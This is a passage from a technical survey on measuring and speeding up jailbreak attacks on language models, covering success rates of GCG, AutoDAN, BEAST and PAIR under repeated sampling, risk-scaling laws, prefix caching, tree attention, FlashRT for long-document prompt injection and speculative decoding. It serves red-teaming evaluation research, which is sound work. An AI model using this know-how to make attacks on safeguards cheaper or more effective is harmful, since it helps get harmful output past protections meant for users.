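The next table gives ASR in percent with one reply and with 50.

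| Target model | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | AutoDAN | BEAST | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25 → 73 | 37 → 84 | 61 → 96 | 9 → 27 | 18 → 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 → 65 | 37 → 68 | 71 → 96 | 21 → 52 | 12 → 36 |
| Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers | 3 → 12 | 4 → 13 | 1 → 8 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 5 |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 6 → 37 | 12 → 54 | 1 → 4 | 0 → 4 | 2 → 12 |

The number of replies can change which model looks safer. Under GCG, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one reply and less safe with 50. The gaps are only seven or eight points on 100 requests, so they could be chance. However, the paper's other set of 250-step GCG results shows the same reversal, although its success rates differ from these by up to 15 points. In that set, GCG succeeds on 20% of requests for Gemma and 37% for Llama 3.1 with one reply, and on 87% and 79% with 50. The two defended models differ more clearly.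 GCG succeeds on 3% and 6% of requests with one reply, which suggests similar protection, but on 12% and 37% with 50.

Attack rankings can also reverse. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, a fixed template that wraps the request in a story, with an attack in which the target model rewrites the request. On Vicuna, DeepInception had a success rate of 32% with one reply, while the rewriting attack reached 64% with up to 25. With at most five replies each, DeepInception reached 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The rewriting attack also had only one starting point in the second test, down from five, so the number of replies may explain only part of the change.

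### Whether optimisation improved the prompt

An attack that requests a reply at every step can appear to be improving its prompts just because it has sampled more replies. To separate the two effects, Beyer and colleagues drew 50 replies to the prompt from each step and compared that prompt's ASR with the first prompt's. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently found better prompts as the search went on. BEAST and AutoDAN each did so on one model. AutoDAN had little room to improve on the two ordinary models, where its hand-written starting templates already worked well.

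A simpler check is to send the original request many times with no attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, this succeeded on 12% of requests with one reply, 31% with ten, 44% with 100 and 61% with 1,000. Generating 1,000 replies uses about as much compute as 11 GCG steps, yet 61% is far above the ASR of a 250-step GCG run with one reply. On the same model, PAIR reached 36% with 50 replies, which is between the unchanged request's results with ten and 100. On Gemma, BEAST reached 27%, which is between the unchanged request's 19% with ten replies and 32% with 100. In these two cases, the attacks may have added little beyond repetition. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing unmodified requests with the same number of replies as the attack, which would make such cases easy to spot.

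GCG improved mainly by making refusals rarer. Harm scores fell into three clusters: refusals, compliant replies that were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful replies. On most models, the share of compliant replies that were harmful hardly changed as the search went on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* similarly found that replies did not clearly become more harmful with further optimisation. REINFORCE-GCG showed the same pattern, although its search uses a judge's ratings and should reward harmfulness directly. Using StrongREJECT for those ratings gave similar results, and the researchers could not explain why.

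Testing with a single reply can also undervalue a loss function. Beyer and colleagues tried a loss that makes the first token of the reply less predictable and uses no target text. After 250 steps on Llama 3.1 8B, it did worse than the usual loss with one reply (29% against 37%) but slightly better with 50 replies (84% against 79%).

### How success grows with the number of replies

Let $p$ be the probability that one reply to a given prompt is harmful. If replies are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one success is

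$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 1\%$, the chance that at least one reply succeeds is 10% for ten replies, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. The failure rate on any single request falls exponentially with the number of replies, but the average over many requests falls more slowly because requests differ in $p$. The table compares three requests whose success probabilities are 10%, 1% and 0.1% with three that each have the average of those probabilities, 3.7%.

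| Replies per request | Average success, different $p$ | Average success, equal $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 25% | 31% |
| 100 | 58% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 88% | almost 100% |

After 100 replies, the attack has almost certainly succeeded on the easiest request, and most of the remaining failures come from the hardest one. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a test set contains many requests with very small $p$, and their density near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the average failure rate after $n$ replies falls as a power law, $n^{-b}$. Each tenfold increase in replies then divides the failure rate by $10^b$. Several leading models followed this pattern in Best-of-N data on HarmBench requests, but Llama 3 8B did not, because the attack succeeded on every request within its budget, leaving no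 group of very hard ones.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this relationship to predict the results of large tests from small ones. Their method, SABER, assumes that $p$ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of attempts $N$,

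$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. If researchers have already measured ASR after $n$ attempts, they can avoid the constant and use

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \bigl(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, an ASR of 60% after 100 attempts and $\alpha = 0.4$ predict 84% after 1,000. Halving the failure rate takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many attempts, which is 5.7 times for $\alpha = 0.4$ and 32 times for $\alpha = 0.2$. (The paper says in one place that a small $\alpha$ means fast growth, but its formula implies the opposite.)

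Feng and colleagues tested SABER on three attacks, two target models and two judges, using 159 HarmBench requests. SABER predicted ASR after 1,000 attempts per request from the results of 100, with an average error of 1.7 points. Putting each request's observed success rate $p$ into $1-(1-p)^N$ gave an average error of 12 points. This simpler method gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts zero chance of ever succeeding.

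Some requests may never succeed, and a beta distribution cannot represent a group with $p$ exactly zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found one group of requests that succeeded on nearly every attempt and another that rarely succeeded. It added a share with $p = 0$ to the model, which makes predicted ASR level off below 100%. A hundred attempts can't reliably distinguish impossible requests from very hard ones, because a request with $p = 0.1\%$ has a 90% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts.

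### What optimisation does to the curve

A good suffix could change the shape of this curve as well as its starting point. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared unchanged requests with prompts from GCG and AutoDAN. Without an attack, the failure rate fell as a power law. With a strong attack, it fell roughly as

$$C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

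where $k$ is the number of replies and $C$, $\nu$ and $\mu$ are constants fitted to the data. In their explanation, $\mu$ is above zero when even the hardest request has some minimum chance of a harmful reply. If that minimum is 1%, the exponential factor alone cuts the failure rate about 150-fold after 500 replies. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed this faster decline under attack, while a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, kept to the power law. On this account, optimisation and sampling work together: the suffix gives the hardest requests a reasonable chance, and repeated replies take advantage of it.

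Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers another explanation for the exponential decline. Any test set has a finite number of requests, so after enough attempts almost all of the remaining decline comes from the hardest breakable request, whose failure rate falls exponentially. In the three-request example above, this happens by 1,000 replies. Biroli found that the exponential part began later when the test set was larger, as this explanation predicts. The experiments show that an exponential curve on a small benchmark is weak evidence for a real effect of optimisation, but they do not rule one out, because they used random changes to prompts and did not include GCG or AutoDAN.

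Biroli also disputes the power law itself. In tests with up to 10,000 attempts, the exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. A model with five parameters predicted failure rates to within a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for SABER's beta distribution. But fitting that model took 30,000 replies per request (300 to each of 100 altered prompts) to predict the outcome of 10,000 attempts, while SABER needs only about 100 replies.

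The five-parameter model also estimates how many replies to take from each altered prompt. Up to a point, another reply to the same prompt is nearly as useful as a reply to a new one. That point ranges from about two replies for Llama 3.1 8B to about 15 for Gemma 2 9B. Best-of-N creates new prompts with almost no compute, so there is little reason to take more than one reply from each. A new GCG prompt takes as much compute as 92 replies, which favours taking many replies from each prompt. However, the five-parameter model does not cover attacks in which each step builds on the last.

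### Whether rare successes should count

A success rate based on 500 replies counts an attack as successful even if one reply is judged harmful and the other 499 are refusals. The judge may also have flagged that one reply by mistake when it was harmless. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether repeated sampling reveals harmful behaviour that training has only made rare, or mostly produces incoherent text that the judge wrongly flags as harmful. They suspect that the first effect matters.

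In the study by Beyer and colleagues, two people checked 400 replies that the judge had flagged. They agreed with the judge on 59% of those from single-reply runs, and on 54% of those where the judge had flagged only one of the replies to a request, which is where sampling was most likely to mislead. After correcting for these errors, the paper reports an ASR for GCG on Llama 3.1 8B of 25% with one reply and 62% with 50. The 25% looks too high, since 59% of the original 32% is 19%. The 62% assumes that the judge's errors on the same request are independent. If the judge were instead wrong about either all or none of the flagged replies to a request, only about 54% of the successes would be real, and ASR with 50 replies would be 35%. Judge errors could therefore account for much of the gain from sampling, but probably not all of it.

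Beyer and colleagues argue that rare successes should count because deployed models answer enormous numbers of requests. If a model receives a million harmful requests a day and complies with 0.1% of them, it gives 1,000 harmful replies a day. This justifies measuring small probabilities, but the best of $n$ replies is the wrong measure of that total. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of complying with every harmful request, and another has a 2% chance on half of them and none on the rest. If each user asks once, both models give the same number of harmful replies on average. If each user asks 500 times, the first model complies at least once with 99% of requests and the second with 50%. ASR after many replies therefore describes the risk from persistent attackers, while the average success rate of a single reply describes the risk from many people who each try once.

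Repeated sampling is also easier against some models than others. Someone running an open model can generate 500 replies in private, using about as much compute as five GCG steps. On a hosted service, the provider could see all 500. He and colleagues count each reply as a separate call to the target, even when one request returns several.

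## Reusing shared computation: prefix caches and tree attention

Each of the 512 candidates in a GCG step is the current suffix with one token changed. A simple program runs the model on the whole text of every candidate, including the request, which never changes. Reusing the results for shared text frees compute for more steps, candidates or replies. A prefix cache reuses the results for everything before the suffix. Tree attention, developed to speed up text generation, also reuses results for longer beginnings that only some candidates share. Apart from rounding, neither method changes the losses that guide the search. The FlashRT system saves more compute on long documents by also reusing results that a token swap has made slightly wrong, so its losses are approximate.

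### The KV cache and its copies

In each layer of a language model, attention gives every token three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process the token at position $t$, the model compares its query $q_t$ with the keys of all tokens up to that position, then uses the resulting scores to take a weighted average of their values:

$$o_t = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t K_{\le t}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\le t}$$

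Here $K_{\le t}$ and $V_{\le t}$ hold the keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its key and value do not depend on anything after it. A program can therefore cache the request's keys and values once, then run the model on only the suffix and target text of each candidate.

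Standard software stores a batch as an array with one row per candidate and needs a matching cache row for each, so it copies the cache 512 times, which takes a lot of memory. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers and keys and values of 4,096 numbers each, one token takes about half a megabyte at 16 bits per number. A 78-token request takes 41 megabytes, and 512 copies take 21 gigabytes, more than the model's weights. Newer models need less memory because several queries share one key and value, which cuts the cache to a quarter of the size in Llama-3-8B.

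Inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang already share cached prefixes between requests. They can score candidates but cannot supply GCG's gradient, because they do not keep the records that PyTorch, the library most attack code uses, needs to compute it.

### One copy for all candidates

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache*, solve the memory problem by copying the cache one layer at a time. Their method, PSKV, stores one copy of the request's keys and values. At each layer, the program expands that layer's part of the cache to cover all the candidates, computes the attention and discards the expanded copy. In the example above, the temporary copy takes about 0.7 gigabytes instead of 21.

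PSKV still allows exact gradients. GCG needs gradients only for the suffix, and the request's keys and values don't depend on the suffix, so the program can treat them as constants. The suffix and target text pass through ordinary PyTorch operations, which record what is needed to compute the gradients. To attack several requests of different lengths together, PSKV pads before each request and after each target text so that all the suffixes line up.

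Wang, Fu and colleagues tested PSKV on 50 HarmBench requests with five models and six attacks. The attacks were GCG; GCQ, a query-based relative of GCG; BEAST; AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter, which each train a suffix generator; and AutoDAN, which is not the attack of that name in earlier sections. The table shows the GCG results, with time in minutes and peak memory in gigabytes across two A100s.

| Target model | No cache | Standard cache | PSKV |
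|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 228 min, 30 GB | 147 min, 100 GB | 146 min, 27 GB |
| Llama-2-7B | 221 min, 35 GB | 142 min, 100 GB | 142 min, 30 GB |
| Llama-3-8B | 288 min, 56 GB | 151 min, 58 GB | 141 min, 41 GB |
| Mistral-7B | 211 min, 34 GB | 138 min, 46 GB | 131 min, 28 GB |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 250 min, 66 GB | 134 min, 54 GB | 135 min, 42 GB |

The paper reports that PSKV takes about 40% less time and 50% less memory, but the two figures use different baselines. The time saving is relative to no cache and averages 39% over the 30 combinations of attack and model. A standard cache is about as fast as PSKV, so this saving comes from caching in general. The memory saving is relative to a standard cache, and it is PSKV's own contribution.

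The 50% figure looks too high for the cases where both methods ran. Over those 21 combinations, the paper's memory figures give an average saving of 39%. In the other nine, the standard cache needed more memory than the two GPUs had, so the exact saving is unknown, but PSKV made caching possible.

Attack success rates barely changed. The largest difference between PSKV and no cache in any combination was 4.7 points, averaged over three runs. In a separate test with ten pairs of GCG runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −2.2 to +3.0 points. On identical inputs at 32-bit precision, all three methods gave exactly the same raw model outputs. At the 16-bit precision used in the main tests, rounding made the cached and uncached outputs differ slightly, while PSKV and the standard cache still matched exactly. A rounding difference can make GCG choose another candidate, so individual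 runs may diverge even when the average success rate stays about the same.

Lower memory use lets an attack score more candidates in one batch, but each candidate still takes compute. On Llama-3-8B, increasing GCG's candidates from 16 to 64 per step left peak memory at 40.8 gigabytes and raised the running time from 40 to 141 minutes. ASR rose from 50% to 62%, a difference of six requests.

### Checking the saving by counting tokens

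A simple count predicts how much arithmetic a prefix cache removes. If $P$ tokens come before the suffix, the suffix has $S$ tokens and the target text has $T$, then the cache removes a share

$$\frac{P}{P+S+T}$$

of the tokens. Wang, Fu and colleagues give HarmBench averages of 78.4 tokens for the request and 93.3 for the target text. With a 20-token suffix, each candidate has 191.7 tokens, and the cache removes 41% of them. GCG's measured time saving averaged 41% over the five models, ranging from 36% on Llama-2 to 51% on Llama-3. Since candidate scoring is mostly compute-bound, removing tokens should save a similar share of the time.

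The match is partly luck. The token count leaves out the chat formatting before the request, which the cache also covers. Twenty such tokens would raise the predicted saving to 46%. But the measured time includes work that caching doesn't reduce, such as choosing the swaps, and this lowers the percentage saved.

The count correctly predicts that caching helps less with long suffixes and more with long requests, but it overstates the saving on Llama-2. It predicts savings of 37% for a 40-token suffix and 34% for a 60-token one, whereas GCG saved 25% in both cases. With longer requests from another dataset, the saving was 43%.

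The saving depends just as much on the length of the target text. With a 20-token target instead of a 93-token one, caching the same request would remove 66% of the tokens. Readers therefore can't work out the saving if a paper reports "with KV cache" but doesn't give the text lengths.

Larger reported speedups usually reflect other changes as well as the prefix cache. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, credited a prefix cache with making GCG five times as fast. In their appendix, they report a larger speedup, from 8.6 seconds a step to 1.2, but say they also reduced the number of candidates and the shortlist of swaps. They used 256 candidates, half the number in GCG's 2023 settings. If they started from 512, that reduction alone would make each step nearly twice as fast, but it also makes the search less thorough.

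### Tree attention

A prefix cache works when every candidate shares the same beginning. When only some of them do, a tree can store each shared beginning once. For example, processing "the red car", "the red bus" and "the blue car" separately takes nine tokens, with one token per word. A tree needs only six because all three phrases begin with "the" and two begin with "the red". The two "car" tokens must stay separate because they follow different words, which gives them different keys and values.

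Miao, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *SpecInfer*, call this a token tree and process all of it in one forward pass. The program lists the tree's tokens in a single row and has the model attend only along the branches. The usual rule, which lets each token attend to everything before it, would let one branch influence another. In the example, "bus" could attend to "car" simply because "car" came earlier in the row. Tree attention prevents this with a mask, a table of numbers that the model adds to the attention scores. For tokens $u$ and $v$,

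$$M_{uv} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \text{ is } u \text{ or one of its ancestors in the tree} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Softmax turns a score of $-\infty$ into a weight of zero, so each token attends only to the tokens on its own path. The program must also number positions by depth in the tree, so "red" and "blue" both get position 2, although one comes after the other in the row. With these two changes, the model computes the same result for each path as it would for that path's text alone.

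Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Medusa*, give an example with two options for the first token and three for the second. This makes six candidates, or 12 tokens if the model processes them separately, but the tree has only $2 + 2 \times 3 = 8$. In general, if each branch splits into $s_k$ options at level $k$, a tree with $K$ levels has

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\prod_{i=1}^{k}s_i$$

tokens. Both papers use such trees for speculative decoding, in which a large model checks several drafted tokens at once.

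Miao and colleagues found that tree attention was as fast as processing each branch separately when batches were small, and up to 1.8 times as fast when they were large. They credit the gain to avoiding repeated attention work and to handling the whole tree in one GPU program instead of many. Small batches probably gain little because they are memory-bound. GCG's candidate scoring resembles the large-batch case.

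Computation for a shared prefix can also be reused when a program needs gradients through every branch. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports speeding up training by up to 40 times, without approximation, by merging conversations that share long prefixes. *Prefix Grouper* (2025) proves that training with a shared prefix produces the same gradients as processing each text separately. GCG doesn't need this, because it computes gradients for only one suffix per step and the remaining work is forward passes. GCG also couldn't get a 40-fold speedup, because its candidates have much less text in common after the request.

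### What a tree would save in GCG

No published attack appears to have measured tree attention on its own. The estimates here are derivations from token counts.

Suppose a swap changes the suffix token at position $i$. The candidate shares the $i-1$ tokens before it with the current suffix. Everything from position $i$ onwards, including the target text, needs recomputing, because each later token attends to the changed one. If the swap is equally likely at each of $S$ positions, the average number of reusable suffix tokens is

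$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}(i-1)=\frac{S-1}{2}$$

For a 20-token suffix, that is 9.5 tokens. A prefix cache already leaves only $S+T$ tokens per candidate, so the tree removes a further share of

$$\frac{(S-1)/2}{S+T}$$

The table uses the HarmBench average of 78.4 tokens for the request.

| Tokens to process per candidate | 93-token target | 20-token target |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 191.7 | 118.4 |
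| Prefix cache | 113.3 | 40.0 |
| Prefix cache and tree | 103.8 | 30.5 |
| **Further saving from the tree** | **8%** | **24%** |

The tree saves little computation when the target text is long, because the target comes last and must be computed separately for each candidate. With a short target, the saving is worthwhile but still much smaller than the prefix cache's. The tree's trunk is the current suffix, which adds only 20 tokens in total to each step.

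A tree would also merge identical candidates. If GCG draws 512 swaps at random from its shortlist of 5,120 and allows repeats, about 25 will duplicate others. Merging them would save another 5%, but deleting duplicates before scoring would save the same amount without a tree.

Tree attention could add more computation than it saves if the code doesn't skip the masked parts. With the 93-token target, the tree for one step would put about 53,000 tokens in a single row. At that length, computing attention scores between all pairs of tokens takes about as much arithmetic as the rest of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the mask then discards nearly all of the scores. *PA1-OPD* (2026), a training method that uses tree attention, limits this overhead with block-sparse attention, which computes only selected blocks of the score table.

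GCG's tree is simple enough that a program could get the same saving without a special mask. It could sort the candidates by swap position into 20 groups of about 26. The candidates in each group share the request and the suffix tokens before the swap, so an ordinary prefix cache works for each group. The forward pass that GCG runs before computing its gradient already computes the keys and values. Even the smallest groups would contain more than 500 tokens, probably enough to keep scoring compute-bound on an H100.

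Restricting swaps to the end of the suffix would save more. If GCG changed only the last five tokens, each candidate would share 17 suffix tokens on average, and the further saving with a 20-token target would rise from 24% to 43%. But most of the suffix could then never change, so this would be a different search and its success rate would need a new test.

### Beam search and repeated replies

Beam search suits tree attention better because it adds tokens only at the end. When BEAST extends a partial suffix, the new candidate shares every token except its last with its parent. Over the 20 steps that build a 20-token suffix, a candidate has 10.5 suffix tokens on average and can reuse 9.5 of them. Compared with a prefix cache alone, this reduces the number of tokens to compute by 31% with a 20-token target and 9% with a 93-token target.

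The target text again limits the gain, because in the last step each candidate reuses 19 of its 20 suffix tokens but still has to process the whole target. A beam search that scored only how natural its text looked, with no target, would process one new token per candidate instead of 10.5, or about 90% less.

Sampling several replies from one prompt is an even simpler case, because the replies share the entire prompt. By the FLOP counts in the previous section, 50 replies take $1.9 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs if the program processes the prompt once and $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ if it processes the prompt again for every reply, so sharing saves 45%. A tree would save little more, because the replies soon diverge.

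In the closest published test of tree-like sharing in an attack, Wang, Fu and colleagues ran BEAST on SGLang, which keeps cached text in a tree and reuses any prefix that a new request shares with an earlier one. The attack took 6 to 9 minutes on SGLang, 14 or 15 with PSKV, and 23 to 26 with no cache.

The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tree, because SGLang also runs the model with faster code. General-purpose serving software isn't always quicker, though, and the same attack took 16 to 18 minutes on vLLM. The paper lists only 13 to 15 gigabytes of memory for SGLang, which is close to the size of the models' weights. That figure probably leaves out most of the cache, so it should not be compared with PSKV's 81 to 120 gigabytes. To isolate the effect of tree attention, researchers would need to run the same attack in the same code with and without sharing inside the suffix.

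### Long documents and approximate losses

Prefix caching helps much less when a lot of text follows the part that changes. This is common in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that a model will read. If the attacker's text sits in the middle of a 16,000-token document, a prefix cache covers the first 8,000 tokens, but the model still has to process the 8,000 that follow for every candidate.

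*FlashRT* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by updating only some of the later tokens. For every candidate, it recomputes the attacker's text, the user's question and the target text. It also recomputes 20% of the document tokens after the attacker's text, choosing those that receive the most attention from the target text. The remaining document tokens keep the keys and values they had with the best attack text so far. In the 16,000-token example, FlashRT processes about 1,600 of the 8,000 later document tokens.

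These old keys and values are slightly wrong for a new candidate, so the loss is an approximation. To stop errors from building up, FlashRT computes the exact loss and refreshes the whole cache whenever it accepts a new best text. It also reduces memory use by approximating the gradient from a random 20% of the document. If 100 candidates in a row bring no improvement, it draws a new sample.

The table compares FlashRT with two alternatives on 50 samples from each of three document datasets. The exact method is an improved version of GCG with a prefix cache and random restarts. The clipped method optimises the attack on a random fifth of the document's sentences, then tries the result on the full document. All three methods attack Llama-3.1-8B, and the times are averages per sample.

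| Dataset | Clipped document | Exact loss | FlashRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 54%, 251 s | 94%, 4,210 s | 94%, 959 s |
| NarrativeQA | 64%, 477 s | 98%, 2,695 s | 98%, 1,040 s |
| GovReport | 62%, 462 s | 100%, 1,132 s | 100%, 520 s |

FlashRT was 2.2 to 4.4 times as fast as the exact method in these tests. The paper's headline speedup of up to seven times is relative to a GCG program that had a prefix cache but no random restarts, so part of that speedup does not come from approximation.

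FlashRT's ASR matched the exact method's in 18 of 19 comparisons and was higher in the other. That is surprisingly close for two random searches. However, eight of the matches were at 100%, where a small loss of effectiveness would be hard to see, and in the other ten both methods may have failed on the same few samples. The tests are good evidence that FlashRT's approximation works on long documents, but they don't guarantee that it works on harder targets.

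The clipped method was faster than FlashRT, but its ASR was 34 to 40 percentage points lower. Wang, Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to inaccurate losses. A text that works in a short excerpt may fail in the full document, and the search does not detect the failure.

Even when an approximation leaves ASR unchanged, the time saved per candidate can overstate the total time saved. Recomputing fewer tokens makes each pass faster but the losses less accurate, so the search needs more passes. On one question-answering dataset, the total time was lowest when FlashRT recomputed about 5% of the later document tokens. The search was also faster when FlashRT chose the tokens by attention, taking 489 seconds on average, compared with 716 when it recomputed a random 20%.

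Wang, Yin and colleagues designed FlashRT for long documents and note that jailbreak prompts are usually short. In an ordinary GCG attack, little follows the suffix except the target text, and the loss depends on all of that text, so FlashRT would have almost nothing left to skip.

### Exact savings and approximations on a risk-compute curve

An exact saving makes each step cheaper but leaves its result unchanged. Researchers can therefore adjust a published risk-compute curve without running the attack again. If an attack needs only a share $r$ of its former compute, then

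$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{new}}(C)=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{old}}(C/r)$$

The hypothetical slow attack from earlier has a success rate that levels off at 90%, with $C_0 = 100$. With 100 units of compute, it succeeds on 57% of requests. If caching removes 41% of its compute, 100 units allow as much search as 169 did before, and the success rate rises to 73%. With 400 units, the attack is already close to its limit, so caching raises the success rate only from 88% to 90%.

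Exact savings can still change the ranking of attacks, because prompts share more text in some attacks than in others. In the earlier example, without a cache or judge, a GCG step with 128 candidates took as many FLOPs as 53 steps of a template attack. If 80 of the 100 tokens in each prompt come before the suffix, caching them reduces this to about 12 steps. The template attack sends one prompt per step, so it gains nothing from sharing between candidates. A comparison should therefore let every attack reuse as much computation as its structure allows, or report results both with and without caching.

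An approximation can change which candidate the search chooses, so researchers need to measure ASR again. The same applies to scoring fewer candidates or limiting where swaps can occur. A paper that introduces an approximation should report the total compute needed to reach a given ASR, including any extra steps. If a saving is supposed to be exact, researchers can first check the code by feeding both versions the same candidates and confirming that the losses differ by no more than rounding error.

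## Draft models: speculative decoding and candidate filtering

A small language model can do part of a large model's work if the large model checks the results. In speculative decoding, the small model drafts a reply and the large model checks every token, so the reply follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Probe Sampling uses a small model to score GCG's candidates, and the large model rescores only some of them, so the search can miss the best candidate. A third method predicts the gradient instead of computing it with GCG's backward pass.

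### How speculative decoding works

Ordinary generation is slow because the model must run once for each new token, but it can score existing text in a single pass. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) uses single-pass scoring to speed up generation. For a given position in the reply, let $q(x)$ be the draft model's probability for token $x$ and $p(x)$ the large model's. One round works as follows.

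1. The draft model generates $\gamma$ tokens, one at a time.
2. The large model processes all of them in one pass, which gives $p$ for each drafted position and for the next one.
3. From left to right, the program accepts each drafted token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$. If it accepts the whole draft, it samples one more token from $p$.

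Each round therefore adds between one and $\gamma + 1$ tokens to the reply.

The table follows one drafted position in a vocabulary of three tokens.

| Token | Large model, $p$ | Draft model, $q$ | Drafted and accepted | Added by correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The draft model proposes B too often, so the program rejects two-fifths of those proposals. It replaces each rejected B with A, the only token that the draft model proposes too rarely. Each token's total probability then matches $p$ exactly. This works for any two distributions, because accepted drafts contribute $\min(p,q)$, corrections contribute $\max(0,p-q)$, and the two add up to $p$. A poor draft model slows generation but doesn't change the output probabilities.

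Speculative decoding therefore leaves an attack's expected ASR unchanged, though individual replies may differ because it uses random numbers differently. Some newer "lossy" variants, including the one in *Margins, Not Windows* (2026), give up the exact match with the target model's output distribution for more speed.

Even a small mismatch can matter when an attack samples many replies. Suppose the large model starts a compliant reply 1% of the time and the draft model 10% of the time. The exact rule accepts a tenth of the compliant openings that the draft model proposes, which keeps the rate at 1%. If a lossy rule accepted half of them, the rate would rise to 5%, and the chance of at least one compliant reply in 50 would rise from about 40% to 92%. Researchers who use a lossy variant should measure ASR again.

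### Less time, more arithmetic

If the program accepts each drafted token with the same independent probability $\alpha$, one check by the large model yields on average

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and four drafted tokens, that is 3.36. The large model processes five tokens in each check, so it does $5/3.36 \approx 1.5$ times as much arithmetic per token of the reply as in ordinary generation.

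Longer drafts waste more arithmetic and eventually slow generation down. The next table assumes $\alpha = 0.8$ and a draft model whose passes each take 5% as long as the large model's. The last two columns are relative to ordinary generation, and the arithmetic figures exclude the draft model's operations.

| Drafted tokens | Tokens gained per check | Large model's arithmetic per token | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
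| 1 | 1.80 | 1.11× | 1.71× |
| 2 | 2.44 | 1.23× | 2.22× |
| 4 | 3.36 | 1.49× | 2.80× |
| 8 | 4.33 | 2.08× | 3.09× |
| 16 | 4.89 | 3.48× | 2.71× |

Speculative decoding speeds up generation despite the extra arithmetic because generation speed is limited by memory bandwidth. An H100 takes 4.2 milliseconds to read the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, whether it then processes one token or five. Without drafting, a 250-token reply takes about 1.05 seconds. If a half-billion-parameter model drafts four tokens before each pass, at 0.3 milliseconds per token, the large model needs only about 74 passes. The reply then takes 0.40 seconds, which is 2.6 times as fast, while the FLOPs rise from 3.5 to 5.5 trillion.

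Speculative decoding would appear as a gain on a risk-compute curve plotted against time and as a loss on one plotted against FLOPs. It would not change a curve that estimates FLOPs from the length of the reply, as Ehghaghi and colleagues do, because that formula leaves out the rejected tokens and the draft model.

Leviathan and colleagues measured the speedup on T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, generating one text at a time. With a 77-million-parameter draft model, translation ran 3.4 times as fast when the model always chose the likeliest token and 2.6 times as fast when it sampled at random. The draft model proposed seven tokens at a time, and the acceptance rate with random sampling was 62%. By the paper's formula, that means about 3.1 times as much arithmetic per token as ordinary decoding. A draft model ten times as large raised the acceptance rate to 71% but reduced the speedup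 to 1.4 times because drafting took longer.

The speedup also depends on the text. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) compared several methods on the same test and found that the original method made Vicuna-33B 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, depending on the task. EAGLE, a later method, made it 2.1 to 2.8 times as fast.

Draft models may predict jailbroken replies less accurately than ordinary text. If a suffix works only on the large model, the draft model will probably begin with a refusal, which the large model will reject. Once the reply contains a few compliant tokens, the draft model may also comply. Leviathan and colleagues measured acceptance rates on translation, summaries, news text and dialogue, so their figures may not apply to jailbroken replies.

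### Why large batches remove the gain

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, so it helps less with large batches, which leave little spare capacity. With the same two models and an H100 at its peak speeds, if the program generates 50 replies together, each check covers 250 tokens. Reading the weights still takes longer than the arithmetic, so the speedup stays at 2.6. With 100 replies, each check covers 500 tokens and becomes compute-bound, so the speedup falls to about 1.7. With 400 replies, even ordinary generation is compute-bound, so speculative decoding, which uses 1.57 times as many FLOPs, takes 1.57 times as long.

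These estimates leave out the time to read the KV cache. With long texts, that reading would keep generation memory-bound at larger batch sizes, so the gain would persist at those sizes. Even then, an attacker working on a single request still benefits more than a researcher who generates replies to hundreds of requests at once.

### Where it helps an attack

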